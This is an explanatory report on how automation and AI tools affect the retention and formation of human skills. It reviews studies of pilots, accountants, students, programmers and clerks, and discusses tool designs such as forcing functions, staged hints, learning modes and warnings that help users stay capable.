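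*Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that the pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of where the aircraft is is "flat-out intellectual work".

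The pilots whose thoughts wandered more while the automation was flying also did worse on these mental tasks. Perhaps following the flight closely preserves the skill even when the computer is flying. Or some pilots may be less attentive in both situations.

Casner and colleagues had no scores from the same pilots earlier in their careers and no comparison group who had flown without automation, so the mental tasks may always have been harder. Still, 1970s research on pilots returning from a break found a similar pattern. Well-learned control skills lasted, but remembering procedures and keeping track of position got much worse within months.

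Other researchers have found that hand-flying itself depends on recent practice. Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues (2010), in *The relationship between manual handling performance and recent flying experience in air transport pilots*, measured how closely pilots kept to the flight path and how they moved the controls. They found that pilots' very recent flying experience was related to how they moved the controls. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the needles*, had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots flew less precisely than short-haul pilots, who make far more landings.

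These results are compatible with Casner's. A pilot can become less precise without making an error large enough to count as significant, so a study that counts only significant errors will miss early loss of skill. *Flying the needles* is better evidence that practice matters than that too much automation has weakened manual skills, which is what Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite it for in their reply to the letters about colonoscopy. Long-haul and short-haul pilots both use a great deal of automation, but short-haul pilots get many more chances to take off and land. The two groups may also differ in other ways.

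Pilots in these simulators also knew that they would be flying by hand, unlike the crew of flight 447. A session that begins with the automation off tests whether a pilot can fly by hand, but not how well the pilot would cope with a sudden handover.

### The accountants who lost their software

Rinta-Kahila's study of accountants whose employer replaced their software is still the clearest account of people who could no longer do their work. According to Scientific American, the accountants had used the old automated system continuously for more than a decade and had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

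The colonoscopy tool left doctors with nearly all their usual work. They still steered the camera, looked at the screen and removed the growths, and in Poland and Japan they also did many examinations without AI. The accountants' software did whole tasks every day for years. The accountants seem to have lost much more skill than the doctors, as one would expect if skills fade through disuse.

The study covers only one company. Nobody tested the accountants before they began using the software, so the study cannot measure how much skill they lost. In an office that has used the same software for ten years, some staff may have joined too late to learn the manual process, so the employer should check which of them ever learned it.

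Before it removed the software, the company could have found the problem in an afternoon by asking a few accountants to process an old month's records by hand.

### Which skills fade first

Research on forgetting gives some idea of how quickly unused skills fade. In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined 189 results from 53 articles on people who had learned a task and then stopped practising it. Performance had fallen by a negligible 0.01 standard deviations after less than a day, and by 1.4 after more than a year. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person after more than a year without practice would perform about as well as someone who was at the 8th percentile before the break.

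This large loss occurred in people who stopped doing a task altogether, often soon after learning it, so the figure is not a forecast for working professionals. An experienced doctor who uses AI on half of all working days still gets plenty of practice on the others. A coding team that has handed all its debugging to an agent more closely resembles the people in these studies, although years of earlier experience should slow the forgetting.

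Arthur and colleagues also found that people retained physical skills better than mental ones, and lost less skill on tasks that demanded speed than on those that demanded accuracy. Casner's pilots likewise controlled the aircraft well but lost track of where it was, and the tasks the accountants forgot were also mental. The skills most at risk are therefore probably remembering the steps of a procedure, keeping track of what a system is doing and working out what has gone wrong.

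Looking carefully for something small, as in colonoscopy, depends on attention as much as memory, so it doesn't fit neatly into either group. Attention can decline within days and recover just as fast, which may be why three studies of the same task disagree.

The evidence for this order is still indirect. The colonoscopy studies measured one visual task, and neither the pilots nor the accountants took a test before automation arrived. None of these studies followed experienced people through years of work with a language model, which can take over reading, planning and checking together. For an employer using a language model, a good first unaided test is a task that people now rarely do themselves, that has several steps to remember, and that someone would have to do quickly if the tool failed. The coding team, for example, could restore last month's broken release on a practice system,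 without the agent or notes.

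## Checking whether learners gain skill

A trainee who starts work with an AI tool has no earlier skill to lose, and will usually improve with or without it. Suppose new insurance clerks spot 20% of faulty claims in their first week. Six months later, clerks who trained with an AI tool spot 60% when working alone, while similar clerks who trained without it spot 75%. The tool's users improved, but by 15 percentage points less than they could have. An employer who tested only the tool's users would see a 40-point rise and conclude that the training was going well.

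### Why the test has to exclude the tool

The work that trainees produce with the tool gives even less warning when they aren't learning. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, distinguishes learners who hand a task over to AI from learners who keep practising and use AI for explanations, hints and checks. Both groups can submit correct work, so correct work doesn't show how much they learned.

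*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in Argentina in which 1,174 adults answered an email from an imaginary boss by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant. Everyone then answered questions about the problem without the assistant.

Among participants who asked the assistant for help with most of the task, those who finished quickly wrote emails about as good as those from participants who took longer. The quick group scored 1.97 standard deviations above people who had spent little time and asked for little help, and the slower group scored 1.88 above them, so a manager reading the emails could not have told the two groups apart. Without the assistant, the quick group's lead shrank to 0.07, while the slower group kept a lead of 0.73.

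Someone also has to supervise the test, because trainees who take it at home may use AI, and their employer would then be measuring the AI's skill. When Shen and Tamkin piloted the programming experiment described below, 35% of the people they had told not to use AI used it anyway. In a second pilot with stricter warnings, about 25% still did. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

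### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 people who programmed regularly in Python to do two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Trio lets a program do several things at once, such as running a timer while it fetches records. Everyone had instructions and web search, and a random half also had a chat assistant, running on GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution. All participants had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

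The AI group scored about 50% on the quiz, and the group without AI scored 67%. (Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) People without AI scored higher at every level of programming experience. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, while 4 of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

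The gap was largest on debugging questions, which asked people to find out why code fails, and smallest on code-reading questions. A typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for a typical AI user. Many errors were typing mistakes, but some came from misunderstanding Trio, and people had to learn how it works to fix them. Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare question types, so the debugging result is tentative. It is still worrying, because debugging is one of the main skills a programmer needs to supervise a coding agent.

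From the screen recordings, they sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
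| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI, while the 12 in the bottom three averaged 33%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious or able ones may have asked for explanations and would have scored well anyway. The gap therefore doesn't show that trainees only need to ask for explanations. The 86% average also comes from only two people. People who copied the AI's code by hand scored about the same on the quiz as those who pasted it, so slowing people down is probably not enough to help them learn.

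Participants had little reason to learn Trio because they were paid a flat fee and told to finish as fast as they could. Shen and Tamkin also cut the number of tasks from five to two so that AI users would not meet more concepts by completing more tasks. This makes the comparison cleaner, but at work a developer with AI may well complete more tasks and learn something from each. However, a modern coding agent leaves less for the developer to do than a chat assistant does, and Shen and Tamkin expect that people would learn even less from working with one.

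### Fractions and reading

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on simpler skills with 1,222 people. Two used fraction problems and the third used reading comprehension. Some participants had a GPT-5 assistant that already held the solution to each problem, so they could get it just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

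| Experiment | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, to make sure participants could do basic fractions. But people with AI could pass that check by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check together removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group. The exclusions therefore removed many of the weakest people from the control group but kept them in the AI group.

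In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues decided whom to exclude using a short test that everyone took before anyone had AI. This removed about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked solutions that disappeared when the AI did, in case the sudden change of screen was distracting. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, which is the better estimate for fractions. It was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not.

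The AI group may have done worse because they had practised less, or because they were less willing to try once the help was removed. Participants could skip problems without penalty, and their pay did not depend on correct answers. The experiments lasted about 15 minutes and tested people immediately, so the effect might disappear by the next day.

In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they used the AI mainly to get answers. These participants solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The groups had done about equally well on the first test, which makes it less likely that the answer-seekers were simply weaker at fractions.

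But the people who had AI and reported not using it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the control group. Neither group got help from AI, so the people who ignored it were probably more motivated to begin with. Some of the people who asked the AI for answers may also have been less motivated, so AI use may not fully explain their poor results.

### An open chatbot and a guided tutor

A trial in a Turkish high school avoids that problem because the researchers decided what kind of help each class received. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published it in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a later simulation based on the trial, describes nearly 1,000 students in 50 classrooms and four 90-minute sessions. Some classes practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot and others with an AI tutor designed to give hints.

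According to Yao, the ordinary chatbot raised grades on practice problems by 48% but lowered grades by 17% on a later exam taken without AI. The guided tutor also raised practice grades, but did not lower exam grades. Liu and colleagues describe the tutor as only partly reducing the harm. Either way, students using the ordinary chatbot got better practice grades while learning less, and the guided tutor's design prevented much or all of the harm.

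### Experiments that found no harm

In the Argentine experiment, less educated participants improved their answers to the boss by 1.24 standard deviations with the AI assistant, and more educated participants by 0.83. After losing the assistant, neither group did worse than similar people who had never had it. The less educated group did 0.17 standard deviations better, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. The more educated group's gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

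The follow-up questions were about the problem participants had just worked on, so someone who had read the AI's diagnosis could repeat it a few minutes later without being able to diagnose another business. Participants also improved only on the question about the problem's root cause, not on the multiple-choice questions. Cruces and colleagues avoid calling the improvement learning for this reason. Their result is evidence against an immediate loss of ability, but it isn't evidence that participants formed a skill.

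Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues have better evidence that people kept something useful. They studied the customer support agents whose AI assistant had helped novices most. Yao reports that when the assistant went down, agents who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. Outages are a useful test because nobody chooses when they happen, and the agents had new customers to help. Some of the extra speed may have come from ordinary experience, and a faster chat isn't necessarily a better one. Still, the result makes it unlikely that novices only copied the assistant's suggestions without learning anything.

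Schools have also had good results. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. In half the classrooms, teachers used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in about half their lessons for eight weeks. Teachers set the goals and opening questions, pupils worked in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had found. Pupils asked for direct answers in only 5% of conversations, and Gemini gave direct solutions in 2% of its messages.

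The pupils who used Gemini gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to the 60th percentile. The margin of error puts the extra gain between 0.03 and 0.49 standard deviations. Google was testing its own product, but an outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists register their trials, lists 1,637 pupils in the final test and 1,423 with complete results.

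The improvement can't be attributed to Gemini alone, because the other classrooms continued with standard lessons, and working in pairs with carefully prepared questions might have helped even without AI. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained most, so an average improvement doesn't mean that the weakest learners are catching up.

University instructors have also had success with AI they designed for their own courses. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, studied 7,200 students in 55 classes. Instructors built practice tutors, coaches that asked questions, and simulated clients for students to interview. The researchers randomly chose which classes got the AI first and compared changes in scores on exams that excluded AI. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations with each class weighted equally,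 and by 0.32 with each student weighted equally. The true effect could be anywhere from near zero to about 0.5.

Even an ordinary chatbot can help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, some with off-the-shelf AI. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a knowledge test taken without it, and the gain was still there a week later.

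### Lower grades at the University of Maryland

A trial at the University of Maryland, led by Jing Liu (not the Liu of the fraction experiments), found the opposite. The university randomly chose which of 30 instructors would have an AI study assistant in their courses for a semester. *AI la facultate*, a report from the Romanian technology site Playtech, gives the results. Among 1,353 students taking the same subjects, those in groups with the assistant received final grades 4.1 points lower on a 100-point scale. Across all 2,379 students, the difference was 2.9 points and was not statistically significant.

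Only about 15% of the students with access to the assistant ever used it, and about 40% of those used it just once. If it had lowered grades only for its users, they would have had to lose about 28 points on average. That is hard to believe, so something else must explain most of the difference in grades.

Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026) quotes the university's provost, Jennifer King Rice, who suggests that offering the assistant may have signalled that AI was acceptable, leading students to use other chatbots. Students may also have gone to fewer office hours. Either could lower grades even if no one opened the assistant. With only 30 instructors, differences in their teaching or marking could also have affected the results. Final grades may also include coursework that students did with AI, so they are a poor measure of unaided skill. The trial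 is therefore weak evidence that using this assistant harmed students, though it is a good reason not to give them a chatbot without guidance.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Time with AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Up to 35 minutes | About 17 points lower on a quiz |
| Liu and colleagues | Part of a 15-minute session | 6 points lower on fractions, after correcting the design |
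| Bastani and colleagues | Four sessions | 17% lower in the exam with an ordinary chatbot |
| Cruces and colleagues | Part of a 20-minute session | No harm, and a small gain for less educated people |
| Contractor and Reyes | One session | 0.27 standard deviations higher |
| Google and Fab AI | Eight weeks | 0.26 standard deviations higher |
| Li and colleagues | An academic term | 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations higher |
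| Maryland trial | A semester | Lower course grades, though few students used the AI |

The length of the experiments can't be the main explanation for their results, even though short ones give people little time to learn how to study with AI. Two short experiments found gains, and Bastani's found harm in four sessions.

The best multi-year evidence comes from Yao, who followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website. Yao could not see who used AI and relied on indirect signs, such as solving more problems on the first attempt. For most users, stronger signs of AI use were associated with slightly slower improvement, a difference of about 6% of the average rating gain. There was no clear link among users who had qualified for major contests that ban AI. Learners who were improving without AI might show the same signs, and the shift did not coincide neatly with ChatGPT's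 release. The study is therefore weak evidence of a small loss for many users, but it suggests that the same practice record can mean different things for different people.

Whether the AI gives direct answers explains more of the difference between these results. In the Turkish school, the version that gave hints avoided much or all of the harm, and the tutors in Sierra Leone seldom gave solutions. But the students in Contractor and Reyes's experiment used ordinary AI and still learned more. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) found that students with unrestricted access to an AI tutor did better than those who had to read the textbook first. The tutor improved results by 0.23 standard deviations overall.

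Learners probably gain less skill when AI does the task they will later have to do alone. In an earlier version of their paper, Contractor and Reyes found that AI users spent less time writing and more time looking for information, and then did better on a knowledge test. In the later version, they found little change in essay quality. The AI users in the fraction experiments could skip the arithmetic that the final problems required, and the developers who handed their coding to AI never practised debugging. An accountant learning to audit could safely let AI format a report, but would learn much less by letting it find the errors.

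Stakes may also affect how much people learn. Shen and Tamkin's developers earned the same whether or not they learned anything, and people in the fraction experiments could skip problems without losing money. Cruces and colleagues based rewards of up to about $18 partly on the questions that participants answered without AI, and Fischer's students were preparing for an exam with a reward. People who expect to need a skill have more reason to read an explanation carefully. However, Maryland's students had grades at stake, and none of these experiments randomly varied the reward for learning. An employer could easily test this by telling one group of trainees in advance that they will have to work without the tool.

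Learners also need to make mistakes and find out why they were wrong. In the fraction experiments, everyone saw the correct solution after a wrong answer, but people who copied the AI made fewer mistakes and so received fewer corrections. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 6,000 middle-school pupils a week after they practised mathematics. Requiring three correct answers in a row before a pupil moved on did not improve learning by itself. Combining that rule with AI help produced an only marginally significant gain on some of the practised material.

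Good feedback won't help learners who ignore it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested Khan Academy's exercises with an AI tutor that coached pupils instead of giving answers. Scores rose by only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, similar to the gains from Khan Academy without AI. At Maryland, students asked for feedback on their own work in just 0.7% of their requests. *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) found that encouraging students in Chile to use an AI assistant did not improve their grades, but guidance on how to use it raised final exam scores by 0.21 standard deviations.

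The most convincing explanation is therefore that AI reduces learning when it replaces learners' own attempts at the skill they need. It can improve learning when it explains ideas, provides more practice or corrects learners' attempts. This difference in use explains most of the results better than the length of the experiment does, but researchers would have to vary the two separately to be sure.

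### Junior staff who are meant to become supervisors

Junior staff have traditionally learned by doing the simpler parts of their seniors' work. A tool can unintentionally take away that opportunity. Yao recounts Matthew Beane's 2019 research on robotic surgery, where an expert at a console needed less help from trainees. The usual ways of learning surgery stopped working, and some trainees found their own ways to practise.

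AI may do the same in offices, but it won't affect every junior equally. Yao also describes a three-month experiment by David Autor and colleagues with patent lawyers. Lawyers wrote better drafts with AI. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than seniors in the control group, but juniors showed no average gain. Juniors who had used AI were more likely than those in the control group to score either poorly or well. Autor and his colleagues think AI helped some juniors learn faster but took the place of learning for others.

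An employer who looked only at the average would miss juniors who were falling behind. These juniors are also hard to spot from their daily work, because AI improves their drafts. Each person who will later supervise the tool therefore needs to take a test without it.

Failing to check whether learners gain skill could leave a firm short of supervisors years later. Suppose a law firm needs two new senior reviewers a year and training takes five years. If half its recruits become good enough, it has to hire four juniors a year. If juniors rely on AI so heavily that only 30% become good enough, it has to hire about seven. If it instead cuts hiring to two a year because AI now does much of the junior work, it will eventually get about three new reviewers every five years instead of the ten it needs. The partners will see lower costs immediately, but they won't see the shortage until five years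 later.

These percentages are invented, and none of the experiments followed trainees until they became supervisors. A firm can start to estimate its own percentages by recording how long recruits take to handle a case alone and how many ever do. It can also give half of a new group the tool immediately and the other half after three months, then compare the two halves just before the second gets it. With only a few recruits, chance will strongly affect the result, so the firm should combine several years' groups before drawing conclusions.

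The test should take place at least a week after the training and use a case the junior has not seen, with someone present to make sure nobody uses AI. Part of it should match the junior's future job. For example, someone who will review contracts could draft a short clause alone, then look for planted errors in a clause written by AI and explain how to correct them. Most of the experiments above tested whether people could do a task themselves, which is not quite the same as noticing when a tool has done it badly.

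Chat records can give an earlier warning. A junior who asks only for finished drafts, and never asks why a clause is necessary, may need help before the next test. But a manager shouldn't mark people down for using AI to write drafts. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the two developers who had AI write their code and then asked questions to understand it averaged 86% on the quiz.

Banning AI would also deprive juniors of help that can be very good. *StudentBench (2026)* found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains for the GRE, an exam for entry to graduate school. A junior whose seniors are too busy to explain anything may learn more from AI than from working alone. Shen and Tamkin did not compare the AI with help from a colleague, so their result doesn't show which of the two a firm should offer.

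Yao cites an MIT committee's suggestion that courses could allow unrestricted AI on assignments if the main assessment excludes it. Employers could similarly let juniors use AI in their daily work but require them to pass an unaided test before they approve other people's work. A junior who failed would still have time to practise, and the firm would avoid appointing a supervisor who depends on the tool to find its own mistakes.

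## Designing tools that keep users capable

A tool that finishes any task on request gives a junior worker little reason to try the work first. Its designers can change that by choosing when the tool gives an answer, how much of the answer it gives at once, and where it makes the user stop and think. Each choice requires time or effort from the user. Most trials have measured whether people make better decisions with the redesigned tool, and fewer have measured whether they can still do the work without it.

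### Asking for the user's judgment first

Designers can hide a tool's advice until the user has recorded an answer. For example, an insurance clerk marks a claim as sound or faulty, sees the tool's verdict, and can then change the answer. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think through a decision before moving on. Doctors used such steps before AI, for example by explicitly ruling out an alternative diagnosis.

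In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested the idea on AI advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation. Others had to decide before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

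| | No AI | AI advice shown at once | AI advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled people's success when the AI was wrong, but people would still have done much better without any AI. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another.

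Overall accuracy hardly changed. Because a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, the totals imply that when the AI was right, people with forcing were right about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for the others. The experiment was too small to establish that this 5-point difference is real, but if it is, it would matter for a more reliable tool. If the AI were wrong in only 5% of cases, the same gains and losses would lower overall accuracy by almost 4 points. Forcing would then make sense only if accepting a wrong suggestion did much more harm than rejecting a right one.

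This experiment only weakly supports the claim people often cite it for, that users dislike the designs that work best. Participants did rate the forcing designs as more complex. They also trusted them slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, but neither difference was significant. The evidence is stronger that trusting and liking the system correlated with doing worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chooses a design by user ratings could therefore pick one that makes errors harder to catch.

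Buçinca and colleagues also concluded that cognitive forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped others, though this depends on the measure. Both groups got much better at choosing which ingredient to remove, but only the first group improved significantly at getting the whole replacement right.

In the trial where an AI compared its assessment with the clinicians', committing to their own assessment first did not visibly help the clinicians. But that AI scored well on its own, so they had fewer of its mistakes to catch.

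Asking for a first judgment also creates a record of what people think before they see the advice, a benefit that none of these trials measured. If a clerk catches fewer faulty claims in first answers in June than in January, the employer has an early sign that the clerk may have lost skill and a reason to run a proper unaided test.

### Hints before answers

A tool can also help in stages. It might start with a question about what the learner has tried, then point to the line with the mistake, then explain the rule, and show the full solution only if the learner is still stuck. This way, the learner does as much of the work as possible. However, it takes longer and annoys anyone who only needed the answer.

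Hints may protect learning without improving it. Straight Arrow's *Is AI helping students learn* reports that in the Turkish school trial, pupils with the hint-giving tutor scored 127% higher in practice than pupils with only a textbook, but about the same in the exam.

Playtech reports that 194 students in an introductory physics course at Harvard each took one lesson with an AI tutor and one in a class with active exercises. The tutor led them through prepared stages and responded to their answers. Their median test score was 4.5 points after the AI lesson and 3.5 after the class, and the AI lesson took a median of 49 minutes instead of about an hour. This is good evidence for a carefully built tutor, but it doesn't isolate the effect of hints, because no group used the same AI without the prepared stages.

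Hints seem to work better when they respond to the learner. Black Enterprise's *AI Tutors, With A Little Human Help, Offer ‘Reliable’ Instruction, Study Finds* (2026) describes a trial with 165 British pupils in which Google's LearnLM drafted replies and human tutors checked them before sending. Pupils corrected their mistakes more than 90% of the time after these conversations, compared with 65% after a pre-written hint. Pupils tutored this way also solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topics, compared with 60.7% for pupils who had only a human tutor. The human tutors changed little or nothing in about three-quarters of the drafts, but the service still had to pay them to read every one.

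Designers can attach a penalty to asking for answers instead of withholding them. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles that varied the cost of asking an AI for help. People asked significantly less often when the cost was higher. Those who used the AI did worse when they later had to work alone, so their scores with it overstated their skill. A training tool could similarly deduct a few points for each hint while keeping the full answer available to someone who is really stuck.

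### Learning modes in commercial assistants

The large AI companies now offer staged help as a setting. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Study Mode for ChatGPT* describes a mode, introduced in July 2025, that responds with questions, hints and quizzes matched to the user's level. Anthropic's Claude has a similar Learning Mode. OpenAI had no published results on learning when it launched Study Mode. The mode was at first only a set of written instructions to the existing model, and OpenAI warned that it could behave inconsistently as a result.

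The Sierra Leone trial of Gemini's Guided Learning is the most encouraging test of such a mode, but those pupils had teachers to set goals and lead discussions. Someone studying alone has no teacher to do this, and can switch Study Mode off at any time.

People may not choose to learn even when a tool makes learning easy. The University of Maryland expected students to use its course assistant for practice quizzes and feedback, according to Maryland Today. Of their 3,460 requests, 73.8% were for direct answers, explanations or solutions. Students may have learned from some of those explanations, but few used the tool as a tutor.

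Learners' own ratings are also a poor guide to which mode works. Hofman's *How note-taking and AI reading aids could work together to support learning* describes an experiment in which more than 400 pupils in England studied history passages. Three days later, they remembered and understood more of what they had read if they had taken notes than if they had used only a chatbot, although many had found the chatbot more helpful. Among pupils who had used the chatbot and taken notes, about a quarter had copied some of the chatbot's text into their notes.

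### Explanations on request

Showing an explanation with every answer has done surprisingly little to help people catch an AI's mistakes. In the meal experiment, people who saw the AI's reasons right away picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people rarely work through each explanation and instead take its presence as a sign that the AI is competent.

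Asking for an explanation takes some effort and usually means the person has a question. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that in Contractor and Reyes's experiment with undergraduates, the gains were concentrated among people who had asked the AI to explain concepts. People who had it generate text lost their gains once they had to work without it. However, like the programmers learning Trio, participants chose how to use the AI.

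EdexLive's *Stanford University review questions AI's role in student learning* reports on a review of 52 papers that tested the effects of AI on students and teachers. Students who handed their work over to AI often struggled later without it. Those who used it for explanations, practice and feedback did better, though not in every study.

Explanations on request don't delay users who don't want them, but the people who most need an explanation may not know to ask for one.

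### Coding agents that teach

*Agents That Teach* (Mehra, Suri and colleagues, 2026) describes SHIELD, a prototype that runs alongside a coding agent and decides when to offer a lesson. Programmers used to learn incidentally while searching for a solution, comparing alternatives and fixing their own mistakes. A coding agent removes most of that work, and SHIELD is meant to restore some of that learning.

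SHIELD first has the coding agent record what it changed, why, what alternatives it considered and how confident it was. A second AI model picks out the concepts involved and compares them with a map of what the programmer already knows. If a concept looks unfamiliar and worth learning, SHIELD adds a question about it to a list the programmer can open at any time. If the programmer answers poorly, SHIELD gives a short lesson, then another question to check whether the lesson worked. SHIELD then updates the map with the result.

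In one example, a programmer asks an agent to fix a payment system that resends failed messages at fixed intervals. The agent makes the system wait longer after each failure and adds a small random delay. SHIELD then prompts the programmer to explain the idea behind the change. A good answer would be that longer waits give a struggling server time to recover, and random delays stop many computers from retrying at the same moment.

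Mehra and colleagues say the lessons in such a system should concern the code at hand, draw on the agent's recorded reasons, stay out of the programmer's way, appear only when useful, suit the programmer's level and end with a check on learning. These aims are sensible, but the only evidence so far is favourable feedback from demonstrations inside Accenture, where the researchers work. They have not yet tested whether programmers learn more.

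The requirement that a tool stay out of the way may be the hardest to reconcile with learning. Programmers can ignore SHIELD's questions, as the Maryland students ignored most of what their assistant offered. Buçinca's forcing designs worked, but on people who could not skip them. SHIELD also tests whether someone can explain a change, which is only part of the skill needed to find and fix a fault. It initially assumes that programmers understand the concepts in code they wrote before, which may not be true of code from years ago.

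A team could test the prototype by giving it to a random half of its programmers for three months. Both groups would then debug an unfamiliar fault without AI. The team should also record how many questions people answered, because a poor result could mean that the lessons don't work or that people didn't use them.

### Showing what the tool will do next

A good display can give operators the situation awareness that the crews of flight 447 and the John S. McCain lacked. AI agents often display a list of their planned steps. A user who reads the list can catch a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it.

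*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether questions make people read an AI's plans more carefully. The researchers gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft, and planted an error in three of the plans. One group answered questions about the assumptions behind each step. Another chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

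People who examined the assumptions accepted faulty work least often and people who answered the what-if questions accepted it most often, but neither group differed significantly from people who answered no questions. A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, gave the opposite ranking. It also reversed which tasks people found hardest, so the researchers may have coded right and wrong answers backwards in that analysis. If so, the assumption questions look more useful than the simple comparison suggests. The experiment is weak evidence for either kind of question until someone repeats it.

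Interviews with another 12 people were more informative about why a plan can fail to help. Putting a plan on the screen doesn't guarantee that anyone reads it. Five of the 12 went straight to the draft, and the questions led people to look at steps and source documents they had skipped.

How much information a tool shows at once also matters. One of the 331 Microsoft developers surveyed in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues, 2026) was building a tool to divide very large AI-written changes into small, related groups. Such changes can touch 90 files at once, which few people could follow in a single list.

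A manager can test whether a display is clear by pausing the tool halfway through a task and asking the operator what it will do next and why. If good operators can't answer, the display should be improved. This test takes a few minutes and is more informative than asking operators whether they find the display clear.

### Warnings and pauses

A tool can also warn users when it is likely to be wrong. In the meal experiment, some participants saw the AI's confidence level whenever it was unsure, but they did not do significantly better than those who saw only its explanation.

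Even fairly good warnings can mislead clerks. Suppose a tool makes errors on 50 of 1,000 insurance claims and flags 40 of them, along with 95 claims it got right. A clerk who checks every flagged claim looks at 135 claims and finds an error in about 30% of them. The other 865 claims contain 10 errors. If the clerk used to check every claim and now checks only the flagged ones, those 10 errors will get through. The employer should therefore have clerks check a random sample of the unflagged claims too.

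The tool can go further and withhold its advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) argues that how people interpret missing advice depends on the explanation they have for it. A clerk who sees a blank box may think the software has crashed. If the tool explains that it has seen very few claims for flood damage, the clerk knows what to be careful about and can use the claim to practice working without help.

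Pauses are most useful just before something that is hard to undo. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, includes an example. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a model with permission to pay a supplier's regular invoices of up to $5,000 should still stop if the supplier's bank details change. This pause rarely interrupts the user, and it gives them a specific thing to check. If the model asked before every payment, users would soon approve out of habit, as can happen with approval prompts for agents.

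A pause should also give people something to do. The 30-second wait in the meal experiment may have worked because people used it to form their own answer. Participants saw a false message that the AI was processing the image. Employers should explain truthfully why a tool makes operators wait, since operators who discover a false explanation will have less reason to believe the tool's warnings.

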